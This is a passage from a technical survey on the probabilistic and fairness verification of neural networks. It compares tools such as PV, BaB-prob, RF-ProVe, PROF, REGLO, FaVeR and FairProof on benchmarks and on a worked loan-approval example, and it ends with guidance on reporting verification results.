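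The comparison with ε-ProVe is less one-sided than these three networks suggest. Boetius and colleagues report that PV found a tighter limit sooner on 13 of the 36 networks to which the property applies. ε-ProVe did especially well where violations are absent or very rare, because sampling can quickly make a high failure rate implausible, while PV has to rule it out box by box. On network 3,2, ε-ProVe reported an upper limit of 0.00% after one second, while PV's limit was still 1.15% after a minute.

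Another ACAS Xu experiment comes close to ε-weakened robustness. Boetius and colleagues took 25 random inputs, let two of the five values vary by up to 5% of their range, and bounded the probability of each instruction. PV took 21 seconds per problem on average, whereas an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, reportedly took 33 minutes on a stronger machine.

MiniACSIncome is a series of eight parity problems, built from US census data to find PV's limits. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the verifier checks parity between the sexes. The first problem uses only sex as an input, and each later one adds an attribute, such as education or weekly working hours. PV solved the first seven in under 30 minutes each, but did not finish the eighth within an hour.

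All the attributes are discrete, so a program can also run the network on every combination of their values and add up the probabilities. This was faster than PV for up to three attributes and slower for four or more. There are 38,000 combinations with four attributes and 2.4 billion with eight. A modern graphics processor could probably run a network of ten neurons on all 2.4 billion in minutes, so exhaustive checking may remain competitive for somewhat larger problems than those where it was faster in the experiment.

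With four attributes, PV took about as long on networks of up to 10,000 neurons as on small ones. Boetius and colleagues caution that the large networks were no more accurate on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple. PV could be much slower on a task that needs a large network.

### Splitting on neurons

PV splits the input space, whereas the best verifiers for ordinary robustness often split on the state of a neuron. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies neuron splitting to probabilities. It builds on PROVEN, a 2019 method that bounds the whole network between two linear functions of the input and computes the probability that each is positive.

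In the running example with s = 0, linear relaxation gives

3x − 1 ≤ z ≤ 4x − 1

The lower function is positive for x above 1/3 and the upper one for x above 1/4. With evenly spread scores, the approval rate is therefore between 0.667 and 0.75. The same calculation for s = 1 gives a rate between 0.533 and 0.722. PROVEN obtains these limits in one pass, without any cuts. These limits place the parity ratio between 0.71 and 1.08, which leaves γ = 0.8 undecided. PROVEN is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot tighten the limits.

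BaB-prob then splits on h2. For s = 0, the network is linear on both halves, and the approval rate is exactly 0.75. For s = 1, the rate is between 0.65 and 0.722. The ratio of the s = 1 rate to the s = 0 rate is therefore at least 0.867, so one split per group is enough to prove parity, whereas PV needed five cuts.

The difficulty is computing the probability of each part. In the example, "h2 is inactive" means x < 0.5. With many inputs, a neuron's state depends on a weighted sum of them, so the parts have slanted sides and there is usually no simple formula for their probability. Boetius and colleagues identified this as the obstacle to neuron splitting in PV. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if the probabilities are exact, but in their experiments they estimate the probabilities by random sampling and report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly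 all verdicts.

They tested whether a network keeps the right answer with a probability of at least 95% when Gaussian noise disturbs the input. Each query had 120 seconds. The table shows the share of queries each method settled on some of the 2025 verification competition's benchmarks, with the better of BaB-prob's two splitting rules:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
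| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

BaB-prob is clearly better than PV on networks with 30 or more inputs, but PV does better on two of the three benchmarks with five or fewer. On fully connected networks, splitting on the earliest undecided neuron usually works best, because its bounds involve no relaxation. On convolutional networks, which have far more neurons, it works better to estimate which split would help most.

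Plain sampling would be a fairer baseline, since these verdicts are also statistical. If 180 random inputs produce no failure, a user can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 99.99% confidence, and running a network 180 times takes a fraction of a second. BaB-prob would have an advantage over this test if it computed the probabilities exactly, but it did not do so in the experiments.

### Using samples to choose the boxes

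Samples can speed up a proof without weakening it if they are used only to choose where to split the inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, draw random inputs and tend to keep those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. They then fit a regression tree, a series of yes/no questions such as "is the speed above 400?", to separate safe samples from unsafe ones. The tree divides the inputs into boxes that follow the boundary between safe and unsafe, and CROWN checks every box. Misleading samples lead to poor splits and a longer search, but the probability bounds remain valid.

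In the running example, a tree fitted to samples with s = 0 might cut at 0.24 and 0.26. Those two cuts put the approval rate between 0.74 and 0.76, whereas repeated halving needs six cuts to get limits as tight.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Their paper says the safety property forbids the output "clear of conflict", which looks like a mistake, since that is the sensible instruction when the other aircraft is far away. Their upper and lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart and took at most six and a half minutes to compute. ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and was slower on every network. But its upper bounds were at least as tight on all nine, so it remains useful for showing that a network is unsafe at least some of the time.

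Basic branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This baseline is weaker than PV, which chooses its cuts more carefully and can report valid bounds whenever it stops. A comparison with PV's cutting rule would better show how much the regression trees add.

Other methods look for the preimage of an output, the set of all inputs that produce it. A preimage shows where a network fails as well as how often. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, which trains many small decision trees on random inputs and collects the boxes that contain only the desired output. It then tests most of these boxes with new samples. With the published settings, a box passes if 1,379 random inputs all give the desired output. A box where more than 0.5% of the inputs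 are wrong has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

On the hardest of four control tasks, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, but about 0.3% of the inputs in those boxes fell outside the preimage. PREMAP, which proves that each of its regions is correct, covered 79% with 1,002 regions in 11 minutes. RF-ProVe's shorter list is easier for an engineer to interpret, but its boxes can overlap, so adding up their volumes may overstate the share they cover.

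RF-ProVe's guarantee is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. First, the 0.1% error rate applies to each box separately, so with a thousand candidates there is a real chance of accepting a bad one. Doubling the number of samples per box would fix this by bringing the combined error rate for all thousand down to 0.1%. Second, RF-ProVe accepts a box without drawing new samples if it already contains enough training samples. The box looked good because of those same samples, so they are not an independent test of it.

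### Certainty and the number of inputs

| Method | How it divides the problem | Guarantee | Main limit as inputs increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | boxes from an SMT solver | certain | solver time |
| PV | boxes, checked by bound propagation | certain | number of boxes |
| ProVe_SLR | boxes, until it knows the exact rate | certain | number of boxes |
| ε-ProVe | boxes, checked by sampling | stated confidence | number of boxes |
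| PROVEN | no division | certain | loose bounds |
| BaB-prob | neuron states | certain in theory, stated confidence in the tests | probability of each part |
| Probabilistic hulls | boxes from a regression tree, checked by bound propagation | certain | number of boxes |
| RF-ProVe | boxes from many decision trees, mostly checked by sampling | stated confidence per box | number of training samples |

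*("Certain" leaves aside rounding errors.)*

Boxes become impractical for networks with many inputs because the number of boxes can double with each added input. Cutting each input's range in half once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, about a billion for 30 inputs and about 10^925 for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photo. A good cutting rule avoids most of these boxes, but only if a few inputs largely determine the output.

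Regression trees delay the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues also tested controllers for a rocket landing, which have nine inputs. The gap between their upper and lower bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and a gap of 65 points gives almost no information. They acknowledge that the method still suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" in the worst case.

A theorem guarantees how much of the preimage RF-ProVe covers, but the number of training samples required also grows exponentially. At the tree depth used in the experiments, even two inputs would require 1.4 million samples, and the experiments used 20,000. The published coverage figures are therefore sampling estimates and do not come from the theorem.

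These limits matter less for verifying fairness than for verifying image classifiers, because a lender's network may take only ten or twenty attributes as input, some with few possible values. That is more than PV could handle on MiniACSIncome, but the gap is not hopeless. For ε-weakened robustness of image classifiers, random sampling is still the practical choice.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

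Proven bounds on a probability hold only for the input distribution specified in the query. The population models in FairSquare's benchmark, for example, use unbounded normal distributions, so they give some probability to people with negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the attributes to realistic ranges, PV's verdict changed from fair to unfair in three of the 18 cases, although the original proofs were correct for the unbounded distributions. In a fourth case, PV no longer reached a verdict within 15 minutes. All four cases involved the same network.

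A proof can include some allowance for error. Suppose the model misplaces at most a share t of each group, so that moving that share of people would make it match reality. Each approval rate can then be wrong by at most t. In the running example, the ratio is at least

(0.65 − t)/(0.75 + t)

which stays above 0.8 for t up to about 0.027. Parity at γ = 0.8 therefore survives if the model misplaces 2% of each group, but not necessarily if it misplaces 3%.

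It is hard to know how large t is, because a model with many attributes can be wrong in ways that don't show up in any single attribute. Sampling real people avoids the need for a model. If a lender runs its network on 100,000 new applicants, half from each group, it can estimate both approval rates to within 0.7 percentage points with about 99.7% confidence. PV can give tighter limits, but on MiniACSIncome those limits apply to a Bayesian network that Boetius and colleagues fitted to a sample of about that size. For a lender with plenty of recent applications, the uncertainty from sampling is probably smaller than the error in such a model.

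## Acting on the result: counterexamples, timeouts, retraining and repair

A verifier returns a counterexample, a proof or no answer. A lender needs to check any of these results before changing its network or telling a regulator that the network is fair.

### Checking a counterexample

The user should first run both people in the counterexample through the network exactly as the lender uses it. If the verifier replaced a sigmoid or softmax with straight segments, the pair may violate the property only in the approximation, as happened in the running example with three sigmoid segments. A false counterexample doesn't settle whether the property holds, so the user has to add segments or split the domain near the pair and run the verifier again. A query that only compares the classes of a ReLU network needs no approximation, so a counterexample that doesn't violate the property in the actual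 network points to a rounding error or a bug.

The pair must also describe people who could exist. Verifiers usually let each attribute vary independently within its range, so they can return a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A linear constraint such as "age minus experience is at least 15" rules out such people with little extra computation. If the verifier then proves fairness, the proof covers only people who satisfy the constraint. Fairify returned 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Such people are unusual but could in principle apply, so excluding them would weaken the property.

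### Checking a proof

A proof applies to one set of weights and one way of preparing the inputs. If the lender rescales the score differently, compresses the weights or retrains on new data, it needs a new proof.

Rounding is a risk even when the network is the right one. For a property with an output tolerance, the user can leave room for small errors by proving a slightly stricter version, such as δ = 0.0999 instead of 0.1. MILP solvers add a less obvious risk, because many encodings switch a constraint off by multiplying a 0-or-1 variable by a large constant M, and the solver Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as zero by default. If M is 10,000, the constraint can be off by 0.1, which is enough to change a decision. Tight bounds on the neurons reduce this error by allowing a smaller M.

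The usefulness of a valid proof depends on the domain and the metric. The running example is perfectly fair on scores from 0.4 to 1 because it approves everyone in that range. A network that gives everyone the same answer always passes the fairness check, so the user should also check how many people the network being verified approves, especially after any retraining or repair to make it fair.

### When the verifier runs out of time

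Splitting the domain more finely is worthwhile if the undecided share is still falling. In the running example, each cut halves that share, so the user can predict how many more cuts are needed. *Correct-By-Construction* reports that Fairify took 178 minutes to process 21 of 16,000 parts on a trained Adult network. At that rate, the whole domain would take about three months, and smaller parts would help only if they were much easier to verify.

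The user can instead weaken the property, for example by allowing the network to fail on a share ε of inputs. This is reasonable if the user fixed ε in advance. If the user raises ε until the network passes, the result only describes the network and should be reported as a description.

Reporting bounds avoids both problems. A MILP solver's upper bound is a valid certificate whenever the solver stops, but its lower bound applies only to the approximated network. Replaying the best pair found so far gives a valid lower bound. For the running example with three segments, the reported bounds on δ_max would be 0.085 and 0.106.

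### The cheapest fix

A developer can make any network satisfy dependency fairness without a solver by setting s = 0 for everyone. The guarantee is exact, and measuring the effect on accuracy takes seconds. Discrimination through correlated attributes remains possible, as it does with withholding s or any other method that guarantees only dependency fairness.

Entering s = 0 is therefore the obvious baseline for fair training and repair. Benussi and colleagues compare their method with networks that never receive the protected attributes, but the other four methods below were tested only against other competitors. These methods are more useful when similar people may also differ in other attributes, because fixing s is then not enough.

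### Training against the worst case

Benussi and colleagues train a network to minimise

λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · |f(x) − f(x*)|

where x* is the person similar to x whose output differs most from x's. For each training example, a MILP solver finds x* by solving the certification problem with one of the two people fixed. Training starts with λ = 1, which ignores fairness, and switches to 0.5 halfway through. The method reduces unfairness around the training data, and a separate run of the full MILP then certifies a δ for all pairs.

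They tested networks with up to two hidden layers and 64 neurons, using the Mahalanobis metric with η = 0.2. Training took about three hours per network. On networks with more than one hidden layer, the certified bound was on average 78,598 times smaller than when they withheld the protected attributes. It was 27,739 times smaller than with SenSR, which uses gradient steps to search for x*. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose slightly.

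Such large factors are a warning sign that a network may give everyone nearly the same probability. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so an average factor of 78,598 means that at least one network had a bound below 0.000013. If 100 steps of size η connect any two people in the domain, that network's probabilities vary by at most 0.0013 across everyone. The network could still separate applicants if the cut-off fell inside that range, but then we couldn't tell from a tiny δ who gets a yes.

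*Correct-By-Construction* retrained networks with this method and found that changing the protected attribute still changed the decision for 1% to 17% of people in the test set, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on COMPAS was 56%, compared with 73% for ordinary training.

Adding a fairness term to the training loss does not guarantee fairness, because training may never bring that term to zero. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites results for CertiFair, which trains with such a term. On German Credit, 5% or 14% of randomly sampled pairs were still counterexamples, depending on the version of the term.

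### Starting from a fair network

*Correct-By-Construction* starts with a network that is already fair and tries to keep it fair. This network has tiny random weights and gives nearly everyone the same answer, which makes it easy to verify. Fairify proved six such networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each.

Training then uses randomised response, a technique from survey research. With a set probability, the program replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value. If there are two groups and the probability is one half, the attribute carries no information, so on average using it does not help the network fit the training data. The method solves for the probability at which the expected updates favour neither group.

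The paper states that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair, but it proves only that each update preserves fairness in expectation, using a linear approximation that holds for small steps. An actual update depends on a random sample, so it can leave a small weight on s. If the running example had started fair and ended with the logit 4x − 1 − 0.001s, applicants with s = 1 would need a score of 0.25025 instead of 0.25, and dependency fairness would fail for scores in between. Larger samples narrow this range but don't eliminate it.

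The trained networks treated everyone in the test data fairly, but the paper reports no verifier run on them and argues that none is needed. Running a verifier would give the most convincing evidence of fairness. Alternatively, the developer could set the weights on s to zero after training. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.8% to 80.2%, and 100 passes through the Adult data took 122 seconds, just 2% longer than ordinary training.

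### Repairing a finished network

Repair methods change the weights of a trained network, which is useful when the developer lacks the original training data.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents PROF, which starts from 100 people in the training data and, for each, the set of everyone similar to them. It works in two steps:

1. It bounds the last hidden layer's outputs over each set, then uses gradient descent to narrow these bounds. A second term in the loss, computed on up to 500 training examples, preserves accuracy.
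2. A MILP solver finds the smallest change to the final layer that puts all the logits in each set on the same side of zero.

The second step multiplies the unknown weight changes by the unknown hidden outputs, and a MILP cannot express these products directly. PROF removes them by replacing the search for the worst hidden output with its dual, an equivalent linear program.

The running example shows why the first step matters. Suppose the repair set contains only the applicant with x = 0.30, whose logit is 0.2 or −0.2 depending on s. The smallest final-layer repair raises the constant from −1 to just above −0.8. The applicant now gets a yes for either value of s, but the two groups' thresholds move to 0.20 and 0.30, so the network treats just as many people unfairly as before. The first step shrinks the weight on s. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the unfair band ten times narrower.

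PROF's guarantee covers only the 100 people and those similar to them. For everyone else, the evidence is statistical, though good. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the share of people in the data with a violation fell from 10.6% to 0.4% on average. Four tools that search for violations found 5% to 16% as many as before repair. Repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. When similar people could also differ slightly in one other attribute, PROF still removed more than 90% of the violations.

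REGLO is meant to guarantee that the outputs of any two similar inputs in the whole domain differ by at most δ. This property covers both individual fairness and global robustness with an output tolerance. Fu and colleagues prove that if a pair violates it, the network must have a steep slope somewhere between the two inputs. A ReLU network has one constant slope in each region where the neuron states stay the same, so a MILP solver can list the regions that are too steep. REGLO then finds the smallest change to the final layer that brings the output gap in those regions within δ, and repeats the search in case the change has created new violations.

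For ReLU networks, this procedure always ends in a successful repair, partly because setting the final layer to zero always works. In the running example, reducing the logit gap from 0.4 to 0.01 requires cutting the weight on h1 from 4 to 0.1. The logit becomes 0.1h1 − 2h2 − 1, which is never positive, so the repaired network is fair because it rejects everyone.

The published fairness experiment did not use the full procedure. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute and δ = 0.01, Fu and colleagues repaired 30 randomly sampled regions. The largest gap found by an attack fell from 1.31 to 0.028, still nearly three times the target, and the verified upper bound was 0.29. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.6%, and the repair took 52 seconds. On a detector of hidden cryptocurrency mining, REGLO met the global robustness property in 3 seconds with 98.2% accuracy, while a competing training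 method took 139 minutes to reach 98.1%.

*Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaVeR, which alternates between verification and repair. When its solver finds a counterexample, FaVeR compares each neuron's output for the two people in it and selects the neurons that differ most. It reduces their incoming weights, starting from the last layer, and undoes any change that lowers accuracy too much. It then runs the solver again. The update rule does not guarantee fairness, and FaVeR can stop while violations remain, so only a final proof from the solver establishes fairness.

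Applied to the running example, the rule selects only the output neuron. An update large enough to fix x = 0.30 moves the two thresholds to 0.30 and 0.40, so the unfair band moves without shrinking. The table compares the repairs:

| Repair of the running example | Score needed, s = 0 | Score needed, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| PROF, second step only, for x = 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
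| FaVeR, one update, for x = 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| REGLO, logit gap of 0.01 | nobody qualifies | nobody qualifies |
| Enter s = 0 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Repaired networks that stop deciding

Fayyazi and colleagues report that FaVeR repaired every network they tested, in 0.2 to 140 seconds each, with an accuracy loss of at most 2.3 percentage points. On some datasets, the networks seem to have become fair by giving everyone the same answer. All five German Credit networks ended with exactly 69.33% accuracy, and four of the five Bank Marketing networks ended with exactly 86.88%. One of the German Credit networks had 69.33% accuracy from the start and never gave similar people different answers.

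The comparison with REGLO in the same paper supports this reading. REGLO's average accuracy on the Bank Marketing networks was 27.87%. If 86.88% of test customers belong to the more common class, this matches the average for five networks, one that always predicts that class and four that always predict the other. PROF's two repaired German Credit networks may also always predict one class, since both ended at 69.67% accuracy with no violations in any test.

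Some of FaVeR's Adult networks kept an accuracy of about 84%, which a network that always gave the same answer could not reach. But after repair, seven of the 26 networks, five of them trained on Adult, still gave two similar people different answers in up to 5.3% of sampled pairs. A network with a valid proof should have no such pairs, unless the samples used a looser definition of similarity. The pairs should be checked against the proven property.

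| Method | What it guarantees | Reported accuracy cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP training | nothing until a separate run certifies δ | none | about 3 hours |
| *Correct-By-Construction* | dependency fairness, in expectation and for small steps | 0.7 points | 2 minutes on Adult, plus 38 to verify the start |
| PROF | same decision for everyone similar to 100 chosen people | 2.3 points | 18 seconds |
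| REGLO | output gap of at most δ, if it finds every violating region | 1 point on German Credit | 52 seconds |
| FaVeR | same decision for similar people, if the final proof succeeds | up to 2.3 points | 0.2–140 seconds |

### Letting an outsider check the certificate

A bank may not want to publish its model's weights, and a customer may not trust a certificate that only the bank can check. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs.

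The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. This prevents it from secretly using different networks for different customers. Each customer then receives a decision, a personal certificate and a proof that the bank computed both from the committed weights. The certificate is a radius η within which the customer's other attributes can change without changing the decision, whatever the value of s.

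To find the radius, FairProof fixes s at each possible value, measures the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and takes the smallest distance. For the applicant with x = 0.40, the distances are 0.15 for s = 0 and 0.05 for s = 1, so the certified radius is 0.05. To keep the cryptography manageable, FairProof calculates a lower bound on each distance, so any error understates the radius.

The algorithm as printed does not check that the decision is the same for every value of s, which the bank also has to prove. At x = 0.30, both distances are 0.05, so the algorithm would issue a certificate of 0.05 to an applicant whose decision depends on s, when the correct radius is zero. The check should add little work because the proof already covers the decision for one value of s.

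On German Credit, generating a proof took 1.17 minutes per customer on average, and the proof and certificate took up 43.5 KB. Customers can check a proof in seconds. The proof reveals nothing about the weights except how many region boundaries the search crossed, although the method assumes the network's architecture is public. The main limitation is network size. The networks tested had only two hidden layers, with six to ten neurons in total. Before deployment, the bank must process every region of the network, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Yadav and colleagues suggest verifying only the final layers of very large networks, but such a proof would not cover the whole decision.

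### What to report

"Verified fair" means little without the details that determine how strong the claim is. The table fills them in for the original running example, using the search with five cuts from the comparison of FairQuant and Fairify:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Network | z = 4h1 − 2h2 − 1, with a yes if z is positive; no scaling of inputs |
| Property | changing s does not change the decision |
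| Metric | two people are similar if their scores are equal |
| Distribution | scores spread evenly, used only to calculate shares |
| Domain | x from 0 to 1; s is 0 or 1 |
| Tolerances | η = 0; permitted share of failures ε = 0.15, fixed in advance; δ and κ not used |
| Tool guarantee | sound; bounds on each part calculated by hand in exact arithmetic |
| Strict verdict | fails: at x = 0.30, the logit is 0.2 for s = 0 and −0.2 for s = 1 |
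| Verdict with permitted failures | passes at ε = 0.15 |
| Shares | 87.5% proved fair, 9.375% proved unfair, 3.125% undecided |
| Approval rates | 75% for s = 0, 65% for s = 1 |

The approval rates show that the network does not pass by giving everyone the same answer. A reader can confirm the strict verdict by running the network on both inputs in the counterexample. The 87.5% may not hold for the real applicants if their scores are spread differently from those assumed.
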